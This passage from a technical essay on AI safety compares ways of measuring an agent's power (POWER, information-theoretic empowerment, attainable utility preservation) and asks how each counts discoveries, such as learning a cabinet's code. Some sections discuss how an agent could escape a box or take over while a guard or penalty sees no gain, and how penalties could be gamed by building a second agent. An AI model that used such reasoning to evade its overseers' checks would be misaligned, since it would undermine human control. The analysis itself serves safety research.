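where ζ is a number greater than 1 that gives extra weight to reliable success. They use 2 in their experiment. A person who can reach any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power.

The robot's model represents a person's limitations in the probabilities of their actions. The modeled person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the person's estimate of how well the action serves the goal. The parameter β represents rationality: at 0 the person chooses at random, and as β increases, the person more reliably chooses the action with the highest Q.

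In this model, extra options can reduce power. Suppose each button achieves a different goal, ζ is 2 and β is 3. With 19 buttons, the person presses the right one about 53% of the time and has about 2.4 bits of power. With 100 buttons, they press the right one only 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits, while a perfect chooser would have 6.6. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot that could choose the number of buttons would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 here. Ordinary POWER, by contrast, never falls when an agent gains an option and keeps the ones it had.

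The metric also depends on what people know, as another of the paper's examples shows. A person wants either task A or task B, and a robot has two buttons, one for each task. If the person doesn't know which button is which, they have a 1/2 chance of getting what they want, and with ζ at 2 their power is −1 bit. (Power can be negative when people have very little control.) If the robot first commits to a labeling, a perfectly rational person gets the right task every time and has 1 bit of power. The buttons may do exactly what they would have done without the commitment, so this is close to a case of pure discovery, although the commitment also restricts what the robot can do.

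However, the basic version of the model allows for occasional mistakes but not for ignorance of the code. In it, people may be unsure what the robot will do, but they see everything else about the situation. Somebody who had never seen the code would be treated as though they knew it and sometimes slipped, so with β at 15 the model would predict that they open the cabinet 99.7% of the time. In a supplement, Heitzig and Potham give another version, in which people act on what they have observed so far. In that version, a person would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the cabinet before reading the code and, with β at 15, a 99.7% chance afterwards.

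Even in that version, the result depends heavily on β. When β is 5, a person would pick the right one of ten buttons 94% of the time, but someone who had just read the code would enter it correctly only 1.5% of the time, because the small chances of entering each of the 9,999 wrong codes add up. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary from one situation to another, which would help here, but then someone has to estimate it for each situation.

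The paper tests the basic approach in a small grid world where a locked door stands between a person and the goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told the person's goal. Unlocking the door gives the person a new option rather than revealing one they already had, so the experiment doesn't show how well the metric handles discoveries. The paper also describes a case where it would matter whose discoveries count. A robot doing research might tell a person everything it finds, but if only the robot can understand some of the findings, it may gain more power than the person.

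Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, generalize the metric by letting the designer supply any model of how people behave given their goals, much as pol can be any function from goals to policies. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training or in the choice of goals could produce convenient but inaccurate models, and so lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behavior. A robot that overestimated how well people pursue their goals would think it had empowered them when it had not. For a penalty on an AI agent's own power, underestimating the agent's planning ability is the more dangerous error, because the agent could then find plans that the penalty had left out.

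## When empowerment rises with knowledge

Both versions of POWER average over a range of goals, but empowerment doesn't involve goals. It measures power, in bits, by how many different results an agent can reliably choose between. Researchers have defined it in several ways since 2005. Under some definitions, an agent that learns the cabinet's code gains no empowerment, and under others it gains almost one bit.

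### Control measured in bits

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even without a bottle in mind, because a corkscrew leaves them better prepared. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) wanted a measure that would apply in the same way to a bacterium near sugar, a chimpanzee in a group or a person with money in the bank. Their measure, first published in 2005, treats the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it by observing what happens afterwards. The more its later observations depend on what it did, the more control it has.

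The entropy of an observation S, written H(S), is the average uncertainty about S before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a code that could equally well be any of 10,000 has 13.3 bits. The mutual information between an action A and a later observation S is the amount by which knowing the action reduces that uncertainty:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S given A)

This quantity depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the agent always does the same thing, knowing its action tells nobody anything new, and the mutual information is 0. Empowerment therefore uses whichever mix of actions gives the highest value, which information theorists call the capacity of the channel:

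Empowerment = maximum over all mixes of actions of I(A; S)

In n-step empowerment, A is a sequence of n actions and S is the observation after the last of them. If the result of every sequence is certain, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of results the agent can tell apart. In a maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can move one square or stay put at each step. Its five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped squares, where it can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most open ones, where it can reach 46.

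### A version in which discoveries never count

Suppose that the agent at the cabinet has an arm and a single attempt, and that all it can observe afterwards is whether the cabinet is open. State-dependent empowerment uses the real effects of each action in the actual state of the world, r:

E(r) = maximum over all mixes of actions of I(A; S given r)

The state includes the code, 7351. If the agent entered 7351 half of the time and waited the other half, its actions would carry 1 bit of information, the most possible with two observations. Empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including this one, even if the agent has no reason to choose it. Empowerment is therefore 1 bit both before and after the agent learns the code. Without an arm, the agent's empowerment is 0 bits, so the technician's visit raises it by 1 bit.

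Klyubin and colleagues suggest imagining the agent without its controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The agent's knowledge of the code is in the controller, so removing the controller also removes the discovery. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, likewise describe empowerment as a property of the state alone. They conclude that in a standard reinforcement learning problem, where neither the agent's body nor the rules of the environment can change, an agent can raise its empowerment only by moving to a state that has more of it. That conclusion is right for this version of empowerment, and a penalty on this version would treat the discovery of the code just as a penalty on ordinary POWER would.

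### What it costs not to know the code

An agent rarely knows the full state of the world, so Salge and colleagues also define empowerment relative to a context, K, which is whatever the agent can tell about its situation from its memory and sensors. To calculate E(K), one works out how likely each action is to produce each result given what the agent knows, finds the capacity, and averages over the contexts the agent might be in. E_free is the capacity for an agent with no information about the current state, and E(R) is the average for an agent that knows the state completely. The three always come in the same order:

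E_free ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R)

Klyubin and colleagues explain this by noting that an agent can always ignore what it observes. It can still use the mix of actions that worked best without the observation, and it may do better by choosing a different mix in each context, entering 7351 in one and 2204 in another.

Knowledge can also raise empowerment without changing the mix of actions. Suppose one of two unlabeled buttons lights a red lamp and the other a green one. To an agent that doesn't know which is which, either button is equally likely to light either lamp, so its choice of button carries 0 bits of information about which lamp will light. Once the agent knows the wiring, the same presses carry 1 bit. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that averaging several channels into one never gives more information than the separate channels carry on average.

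On the keypad, an attempt opens the cabinet with some probability q, and waiting never opens it. Engineers call this a Z-channel, and its capacity in bits is

log₂(1 + q(1 − q)^((1 − q)/q))

| Digits known | Chance that one attempt succeeds (q) | Empowerment with one attempt | Attempts that give the same empowerment with no digits known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.00005 bits | 1 |
| One | 0.001 | 0.0005 bits | 10 |
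| Two | 0.01 | 0.0053 bits | 100 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.055 bits | 1,000 |
| All four | 1 | 1 bit | 10,000 |

Here E_free is 0.00005 bits and E(R) is 1 bit, and the empowerment of an agent that knows some of the digits is between the two. Learning the last digit adds about 0.945 bits, far more than the other three together. Salge and colleagues also consider the smallest context that raises an agent's empowerment to E(R). For the cabinet, that context is just the code, so the agent has to learn 13.3 bits about the world to gain 1 bit of control over it.

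The last column of the table applies if wrong entries carry no penalty and the cabinet stays open once the agent has opened it. An agent that doesn't know the code can then try a different one at every step, and over a horizon of n steps it succeeds with probability n/10,000. Over 10,000 steps it has 1 bit of empowerment, as much as an agent that knows the code. Learning the code therefore adds nothing over that horizon, but it adds almost the whole bit over one step. A designer who measures empowerment decides how much learning the code counts by choosing the horizon.

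The inequality holds only on average, and learning can lower empowerment. Suppose an agent finds a lever that is equally likely to work a lamp or to do nothing. As far as the agent can tell, pulling it lights the lamp with probability 1/2, which gives the agent 0.32 bits of empowerment. The agent then tests the lever. If the lamp lights, the agent has 1 bit, and if it doesn't, the agent has 0. The average afterwards is 0.5 bits, which is more than 0.32, but half the time the agent ends up with less than it had before. This can't happen when the agent learns the code to the cabinet, because it will be equally able to open the door whichever of the 10,000 possible codes is the right one.

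Even E(K) doesn't rise when the agent discovers something by thinking. If K includes records that imply the code, empowerment is already 1 bit before the agent has worked the code out, as in Moore's idealized logic. Klyubin and colleagues developed a partial remedy for a different purpose. An agent's full history soon becomes too long to handle, so they replace it with a small machine that updates a limited memory after each action and observation. They judge the machine by how far its memory raises empowerment above E_free. If the memory could hold a four-digit code but not the records, working out the code would raise empowerment.

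### What the agent can observe afterwards

Empowerment covers only the results that an agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this in a grid world with a box in the middle, where the agent could again move one square or stay put at each step. They mapped five-step empowerment in four cases, according to whether the agent could push the box and whether it could see the box.

If the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere, as though there were no box. If it could also see the box, empowerment rose nearby, because two routes to the same square might leave the box in different places. Seeing the box let the agent tell apart states it could already produce, and Salge and colleagues stress that its actions did not lead to any new states of the world. An immovable box blocked the agent's way and lowered empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent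 could see it.

A better sensor isn't quite a discovery, since it changes the agent's equipment and not its beliefs. But the experiment shows that even empowerment computed from the real dynamics depends on what goes on inside the agent. It also leaves the designer with another choice. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, build that choice into the formula as a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future state to count. For the cabinet, with one attempt, the choice of sensor decides how much the discovery is worth:

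| What the agent observes after acting | Empowerment without the code | Empowerment with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the cabinet is open | 0.00005 bits | 1 bit |
| Whether it is open, shut or jammed | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| The same, and a display of the digits entered | 13.3 bits | 13.3 bits |

If the agent can see whether the lock has jammed, it can already reliably produce two results, leaving the lock alone or jamming it, and learning the code adds only a third, opening the cabinet. If the lock has a display, every code entered produces a different observation, whether or not the cabinet opens. The agent's empowerment is then already the maximum that 10,000 codes and the option to wait allow, so learning which code works adds nothing.

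Salge and colleagues describe the general version of this problem. If an agent can sense every action it has taken, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of action sequences, which is the same in every state. Empowerment is also the same in every state when the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach any state from any other. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful and knowing that nothing in the world stands out to them.

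### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Most calculations of empowerment are open-loop, meaning the agent fixes all its actions in advance. In the closed-loop version, later actions can respond to earlier observations. This takes much more computation, and Salge and colleagues expected the two versions to differ little in most scenarios.

For discoveries, however, the difference can be large. Suppose a sheet of paper beside the keypad shows the code, reading it takes one step, and the agent has one attempt. If we consider only the state of the door after two steps, open-loop empowerment is 0.00005 bits before the agent reads the paper, because the agent has to pick a code before it starts. Closed-loop empowerment is already 1 bit, because the agent could read the paper and then enter the code. After the agent has read the paper, both are 1 bit. Penalizing gains in open-loop empowerment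 would therefore penalize the agent by almost a full bit for reading the paper, while using closed-loop empowerment instead would result in no penalty.

The closed-loop figure is 1 bit even if the agent doesn't know that the paper concerns the cabinet, because the maximum covers every possible policy, including "enter whatever is on the paper". To leave out plans that the agent would never think of, the designer has to restrict the policies or use the agent's own model. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define closed-loop empowerment relative to a set of agents, which the designer can choose, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They mention leaving out agents that need more memory or computing power than is available. As with pol, the designer would have to decide where to set the limit.

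The alternative is to use the agent's own model of what its actions do. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) distinguish the true probabilities, which the agent generally has no access to, from the probabilities in its model. An agent that calculates its own empowerment has to use its model, so the result changes whenever the model does. It would calculate 0 bits of control over the door if it thought the keypad worked the lights, and 1 bit if it were wrongly sure the code was 1234. Salge and colleagues call such a figure the agent's approximation of its own empowerment. If the penalty is based on this approximation, an agent that has learned very little about its surroundings will look safe.

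### Penalizing empowerment

Empowerment researchers mostly want agents to have more of it. Schneider and colleagues, for instance, train agents to seek empowered states so that they learn later tasks faster. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues instead considered subtracting empowerment from an agent's reward to limit its potential influence, but they immediately gave reasons why the idea "as written would not quite work".

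One problem is that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world, not how much is at stake. Amodei and colleagues imagine a button that cuts the power to a million houses. An agent that can press the button or leave it alone has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as if the button rang a doorbell. Learning the cabinet's code also adds at most 1 bit under the door-only sensor, whether the cabinet holds paper clips or a deadly virus. A penalty large enough to stop an agent from learning the code to a cabinet that holds the virus would also stop it from learning the code to one that holds paper clips.

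They also imagine somebody writing down everything the agent does. The environment then contains a perfect record of the agent's actions, so the agent's empowerment is as high as it can be, though it may be affecting nothing else. The keypad's display also records the agent's actions. Such a record makes empowerment too high to begin with, and it can also hide the increase when the agent learns something dangerous. Their remaining objection is the perverse incentive to destroy the vase.

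Amodei and colleagues were still encouraged that such a simple formula captured a very general idea of influence, and hoped that others would find better variants. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) suggests minimizing only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. For an agent that learns the code, such a penalty would presumably depend on whether anyone could undo the effects of opening the cabinet. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers penalizing only reductions in empowerment compared with a baseline. This penalty would not apply to discovering the code, since that kind of discovery never reduces empowerment, but according to the paper it would miss some side effects.

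Turner objects that empowerment is "discontinuously sensitive" to the horizon, which the designer has to pick arbitrarily. If the agent knows the code but needs 20 steps to walk to the cabinet and one more to enter the code, its control over the door is 0 bits at a horizon of 20 and 1 bit at a horizon of 21. The attainable utility of the same goal falls gradually as the walk gets longer.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues add that lengthening the horizon may not solve the problem. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even, so it never approaches a limit. This happens if an agent in a hallway enters one of two rooms at every odd step and has to return at every even one. Its empowerment in the hallway is 1 bit for one step, 0 for two, 1 for three, and so on.

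They also show that two agents can have equal empowerment at every horizon but unequal control. Suppose one agent chooses which of two rooms to visit on Monday, and that choice also determines where it goes on Tuesday. Another agent can choose separately each day. Both have 1 bit of empowerment over one day and 1 bit over two, because n-step empowerment depends only on where the agent can end up. If the first agent discovered that it could choose separately on Tuesday, its empowerment would not change.

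Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring an agent's influence over the whole path, instead of the last observation, could repair this. Schneider and colleagues later found that a 32-step horizon made empowerment nearly uniform across their grid world, so they add up the empowerment for every horizon, multiplying each longer one by a further factor λ between 0 and 1. In the version of the cabinet with unlimited attempts, this sum still rises when the agent learns the code. With λ at 0.9 and a long episode, it is about 0.005 for an agent that doesn't know the code and 10 for one that does. The designer now has to pick λ instead of a single horizon, and the problems with sensors and stakes remain.

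### Empowerment and the agent's actual behavior

All of these versions measure what an agent could do with the best mix of actions. One can also measure the influence of its actual behavior. Abel and colleagues' definition allows this because the set of agents may contain just one, leaving nothing to maximize over. They pair it with plasticity, which measures influence in the opposite direction, as the amount of information that passes from an agent's observations into its actions. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it.

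An agent provably can't maximize both empowerment and plasticity over the same stretch of time, because their sum has a limit that depends on how many actions and observations are possible. One illustration is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can't learn anything new from the light. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something from it.

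The limit applies only within a single stretch of time, so learning need not reduce an agent's power overall. An agent can read the code on Monday, when the paper influences the agent, and open the cabinet on Tuesday, when the agent influences the cabinet. Abel and colleagues note that agents may alternate between such phases.

Their measure, plasticity, also misses discoveries in a fully deterministic environment, where it is always 0 because nothing the agent observes could have been different. Reading a fixed code from a fixed sheet of paper would count as having no influence on the agent, even though the agent types something different as a result. If we treat the code as random, the same reading can carry up to 13.3 bits. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could instead measure how observations influence an agent's beliefs or memory.

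Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply the idea of actual influence to AI systems that browse websites and use software. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between an agent's action and the state a random number of steps later, given the current state, while the agent follows its own policy. Suppose an agent tries to open the cabinet half of the time and otherwise waits. Its effective empowerment is 1 bit if it knows the code, but below 0.001 bits if it guesses at random, even when we use the true code in the calculation. An agent that knows the code and always opens the cabinet has 0 bits, because its actions never vary. Song and colleagues vary their agents' behavior by giving them many different goals.

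They estimate the quantity from transcripts. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. They then train one network to recognize which later observation follows from the current one, and a second to do the same when it is also given the action. The difference between the two networks' scores indicates how much the action affects what is observed later. In two small test worlds where they could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

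Some of their results come close to measuring what agents discover by thinking. In a grid world with movable boxes, agents that reasoned in writing before each move had 0.19 bits of effective empowerment, and agents without that instruction had 0.01. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the figures were 0.29 and 0.09. Letting agents remember their last three steps raised the figure there from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. The rules of both games stayed the same, so the gains came from the agents' ability to find and carry out plans.

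Song and colleagues also built a test that resembles the cabinet. They removed the automatic login from a shopping website's administration panel, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. It never did so without a memory, and neither did the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Typing valid login details averaged 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones averaged −0.094. (The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information can't.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames alone.

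The experiment shows that a monitor could flag a login as an important step without a list of important steps. It doesn't show that the score rises when the agent learns the password, because Song and colleagues compared typing actions, which change what the website will let the agent do. Isolating the effect of the discovery would require comparing the agent's score just before and just after it read the hidden page.

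The estimates also went wrong in ways that Amodei and colleagues' example of the scribe suggests they would. In a customer service test where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, the smaller models invented many different invalid commands. Each command produced its own error message, so the models' actions visibly affected what they observed next, and the smallest model received the highest empowerment estimate. A penalty based on that estimate would have been largest for the least capable model.

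## Discoveries the agent expects and discoveries that surprise it

An agent that already knew where to look up the cabinet's code gains little, by its own estimate, from reading it. More generally, an agent with consistent beliefs never expects its estimates to move in a particular direction. This makes it hard to say when an agent gains power, whether through a discovery or an acquisition.

### Conservation of expected evidence

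Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described how witch trials worked. The court took an evil life as proof of the accused's guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, reasoning that witches pretend to be virtuous. This is inconsistent, because if a good life is evidence of guilt, an evil life has to be evidence of innocence.

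The principle follows from the rules of probability. For any hypothesis H and any possible piece of evidence E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the agent's present confidence in H. The right side is the average of the levels of confidence it might have after looking, each weighted by its probability. An agent that expects to become more confident on average should therefore be more confident already. It can still think a small change in one direction is likely, as long as a larger but less likely change in the other direction balances it. If an agent is 90% sure a door is unlocked, trying the handle has a 90% chance of raising its confidence by 10 percentage points and a 10% chance of lowering it by 90.

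This restricts only what the agent can expect. Someone who knows the truth can often predict which way the agent's beliefs will move. In an example from *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, two rival hypotheses start with a probability of 0.5 each. The data raise the probability of the first to 0.60 on average if it is true, and lower it to 0.40 on average if it is false. Likewise, a designer who knows about an option can foresee that the agent will rate its own abilities more highly, even though the agent can't.

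### What the agent expects to learn already counts

The same principle applies to values. Let b be the agent's belief state, meaning the probabilities it gives to the different ways the world might be. If the agent's best move is to look at something, and looking brings no reward and takes no time, then

V(b) = sum over possible observations o of P(o given b) × V(b after seeing o)

Suppose a delivery robot can take a road or a tunnel. The road earns a reward of 0.5 because the parcel arrives late. The tunnel earns 1 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked, and the robot thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it is open. Without more information, the robot takes the road, and its attainable utility is 0.5.

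Now suppose the robot learns of a map that shows whether the tunnel is open. It will take the tunnel if the map shows an open one and the road otherwise, so before it reads the map its attainable utility is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

The extra 0.2 is the map's value of information, which is how much better the robot expects to do by looking before it chooses. Reading the map then changes the estimate to 1 or to 0.5. The robot has a 0.4 chance of gaining 0.3 and a 0.6 chance of losing 0.2, and these average out to zero. If the tunnel is in fact open, the estimates run as follows:

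| What has happened | Robot's own estimate | Estimate by somebody who knows the tunnel is open |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't know of any map | 0.5 | 1 |
| It learns that there is a map | 0.7 | 1 |
| It reads that the tunnel is open | 1 | 1 |
| It enters the tunnel | 1 | 1 |

The robot's estimate of its own power rises when it hears about the map and again when it reads the map, but not when it uses the tunnel. Hearing about the map was a surprise. If the robot had thought there was a 10% chance of coming across one, its estimate would have started at 0.52.

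Discounting also makes the robot's estimate rise in a way the robot can foresee. With γ at 0.9, the estimate grows by a factor of 1/0.9 with each step that brings the reward closer, even if the robot learns nothing.

The average penalty can still be positive when the average change is zero. If the designer penalizes the size of the change after the robot reads the map, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.24. If the designer averages over the possible readings before comparing the result with the robot's earlier estimate, the penalty for reading is 0. Attainable utility preservation also averages first, but it compares the result with doing nothing.

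### Does an agent gain power that it could foresee?

These results create a puzzle for anyone who wants to penalize gains in power. Leaving discounting aside, a consistent agent can never expect its attainable utility for any goal to rise, because the current value already assumes it takes the best action for that goal. It can't expect an average over many goals to rise either. In Turner and colleagues' environment with five outcomes, a fully informed agent's POWER falls whether it goes left or right. Going right still counts as seeking power, but only because Turner and colleagues compare it with going left.

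Rob Miles asked how the power of the agent in the box could ever change over time if it already has the power to leave once it can think of a plan. Turner (TurnTrout) called this "the big issue" with thinking about power in terms of optimal value. Turner answered that an agent with consistent beliefs won't expect to gain power, because of conservation of expected evidence, but will see itself gain or lose power when something surprises it. For example, if Turner thought the box was too hard to escape from, Turner's own estimate of power would go up only when somebody opened it.

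The reply gives a definite answer about when the agent gains power, but the answer is awkward for designers. Suppose the agent in the box thinks it has a 5% chance of ever coming up with a plan, and that any such plan would work with probability 0.8. Its attainable utility for a goal outside the box is then 0.04. The estimate rises to 0.8 when the agent thinks of a plan, and to 1 when it gets out. About four fifths of the gain comes while the agent is still in the box and a guard would see nothing happen.

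Surprises can also reduce an agent's power. In an example from *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an agent believes there is a 0.1% chance that a human will switch it off. It then sees the human getting the off-switch ready. Without having done anything, the agent now expects to attain almost nothing, and it judges its next actions against this new expectation.

A commenter on an online forum asked Turner a version of Miles's question: if an agent can become more able to maximize its utility, doesn't it already have that ability? Turner replied that being able to get a return of 10 from one's current position is very different from having taken over the planet and being able to get 100. That is true, but it needs explaining, because an agent certain that it could take over the planet immediately would already put its return at 100. One explanation is delay. With γ at 0.99, a return of 100 that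 is 229 steps away is worth only about 10 now. Another is risk, since a takeover with a 10% chance of success is also worth about 10, and success would then be a surprise. Turner also referred the commenter to *Conservative Agency*, which measures gains against doing nothing, so a gain does not have to surprise the agent.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took the objection further. Turner had suggested that designers might stop even superintelligent agents from seeking power by penalizing them for becoming more able to achieve their own goals. Shah replied that this could not work for an optimal agent. In a world without chance, an agent that predicts everything correctly never revises its estimate of what it can achieve, so it could take over the planet without penalty if it had planned to from the start. Turner agreed elsewhere that adding chance to the world doesn't help, because the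 agent's expected gain is still zero.

Turner argued that the penalty should apply to gains in power as people intuitively perceive them. Shah asked for an example of how a perfectly informed agent could change its power, and Turner suggested making a lot of money. Turner thought our intuitive sense of power depends on the opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and exploit, and money adds to those even if the agent always knew it would get rich. Shah thought this made the proposal too easy, because a penalty on intuitive gains in power would work if anyone could specify it, but so would a reward for being nice. Turner could answer that power is easier than niceness to define without mentioning people, but Shah's original objection would then apply to that definition.

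Shah's objection holds for any penalty that compares an agent's current estimate with its earlier one. Turner's example about money avoids the objection by using a less capable observer's judgment. By that standard, getting rich counts as a gain whether or not the agent foresaw it. However, if the agent thinks of a plan that no human could have found, the observer sees no gain until the agent acts on it.

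Shah saw two ways that working versions of the penalty might avoid the problem. The first is to track goals that the agent isn't pursuing, since its prospects of achieving them change even when it foresees everything. Shah considered this a good stand-in for power, but one that an agent could game, for instance by building a second agent to act for it. The second is to compare the agent's beliefs with deliberately "dumber" ones, such as what it could attain after several steps of doing nothing or acting at random, but this makes little use of what the agent understands about its environment.

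The argument made Turner more pessimistic about finding a clean definition of "don't gain power". Turner suspected that people use a rough rule of thumb to judge that someone else has gained power. Shah suggested studying worlds with several agents, where no agent is larger than its environment and so none can predict everything.

### Options missing from the agent's model

Conservation of expected evidence assumes that the agent has already given every possibility a probability. The delivery robot knew about the tunnel and was only unsure whether it was open. If it had never thought of tunnels, it would have had no probability that the tunnel was open, so no observation could have raised it.

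Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, study how beliefs should change when somebody becomes aware of something new. They distinguish new actions, new consequences and new links between the two. When physicists discovered how to start a nuclear chain reaction, they gained a new action whose consequences, electricity and explosions, were already known. Syphilis was a new consequence of an old action. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realizing that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever would breed there. When people later discovered this, they became aware of a new link between the bowls and the disease.

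In Karni and Vierø's model, a possible state of the world specifies what each action would lead to. With two actions and two consequences, there are four possible states. Adding a third consequence raises the number to nine. Adding a third action instead raises it to eight, because each of the original four states splits in two. Ordinary Bayesian learning can only rule states out, so Karni and Vierø add a rule for bringing new ones in. The rule reduces the old states' probabilities by the same proportion to make room for the new ones, so the ratios between the old ones don't change. Suppose the robot thinks that taking the road will get its parcel delivered with probability 0.75 and lost with probability 0.25. It then learns that thieves sometimes steal the whole robot, and gives this a probability of 0.2. The other two probabilities fall to 0.6 and 0.2, keeping their ratio of three to one.

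Discovering a new action, such as the tunnel, can leave the robot's beliefs about the road unchanged, because the split states together keep the probability of the original. If the robot has no map and gives the tunnel a probability p of being open, its attainable utility becomes the higher of 0.5 and p. Discovering an action can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged, so the changes no longer average out to zero. The entire gain comes when the agent becomes aware of the action, because the agent had not allowed for any of that gain beforehand. But discovering a new consequence, such as theft, can lower the estimate.

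The size of the gain depends on p, and Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't determine the probability of anything new. They answer that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either. That is a fair defense of their rule, but designers who wanted to calculate a penalty in advance would still need another source for p.

An agent may also suspect that there are actions it could take but doesn't know about. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) gives such an agent an "explore" action, which doesn't change the state of the world but may reveal a new action. In chess, the agent explores by thinking. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) says that robots typically have an extremely large number of possible actions, only a few of which are useful.

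The agent's chance of discovering an action on each attempt depends on how many actions remain to be found and how many attempts have failed. Failures can raise this chance, as when someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has less of the phone left to search. They can also lower it, as when someone looking for a proof fails repeatedly and begins to suspect that there may be no proof. Halpern and colleagues show that these probabilities determine whether the agent can ever learn to act nearly optimally. For example, if one action is missing and the chance of finding it on attempt t is 1/(t + 1), the agent has a 99% chance of finding it within 99 attempts. If the chance is 1/(t + 1)², the agent has only a 50% chance of finding it even if it searches forever.

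An agent that suspects it has undiscovered options can count part of a discovery's value in advance, even if it can't describe what it will find. If it thinks a search has an even chance of revealing an action worth 1, and its other options are worth nothing, it can value its position at 0.5, ignoring the time the search takes. A successful search then raises that value by 0.5. An agent that had no idea it was missing anything would gain the full 1 from the same discovery.

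Some learning methods are designed to depart from conservation. Halpern and colleagues build on an algorithm called RMAX, which initially assumes that every action leads to the highest possible reward, and this encourages the agent to try everything. As the agent learns what its actions do, its estimates mostly fall, even while it gets better at achieving its goals. A penalty on increases in the agent's estimate would not apply to most of that learning.

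### Discoveries made by thinking

Like the agents in Moore's idealized logic, a perfect Bayesian agent can't discover anything by thought alone. To explain why, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of any statement that implies it, so the agent must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

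*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such an agent, Alexei, who plays a video game. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but for any game he knows what every sequence of inputs would do. He looks for information only to work out which game it is, not to improve how he thinks.

Real agents have to work things out. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a reasoner with no efficient way to find a distant digit of π should give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. They describe algorithms, called logical inductors, that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. The probabilities are like prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true. Roughly speaking, no trading strategy that a computer could calculate efficiently can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

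*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that an inductor's current probabilities come to match those it expects to have later, even if it learns only by thinking for longer. Its probabilities act as market prices, and if a price were predictably going to rise, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. Conservation of expected evidence therefore holds for this kind of reasoner too, but only in the long run, so its estimates may still drift predictably early on.

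For such a reasoner, thinking is much like reading a map. Suppose a building has ten exits, numbered 0 to 9, and the agent knows that only the exit whose number matches that digit of π is unlocked. It can try one exit. If it has no time to calculate the digit, its attainable utility for getting out is 0.1. If it has a program that will certainly produce the digit in time, its attainable utility is already 1, apart from discounting, and running the program does not increase it.

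An agent searching for an escape plan, by contrast, doesn't know whether one exists. Its estimate rises when it thinks of a plan, and rises more the less likely success had seemed. Designers could find that moment hard to detect. They can record when an agent opens a file, but they may have no record of when it reached a conclusion unless it writes down its reasoning.

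## How attainable utility preservation treats learning

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an action for changing what the agent can achieve, compared with doing nothing. Its formula never penalizes the agent for learning itself, but it can penalize an action that the agent expects to teach it something.

### The formula and the order of events

The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which need not include the goal the agent is pursuing. For each one, the agent compares the Q-value of an action with the Q-value of doing nothing for one step. The penalty is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

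Penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The agent then maximizes its ordinary reward R minus a scaled version of this penalty:

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

A larger λ makes the penalty stricter. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how far R might be from the right goal. They usually set the scale to the sum of the auxiliary Q-values of doing nothing, so the penalty is relative to what the agent could achieve anyway.

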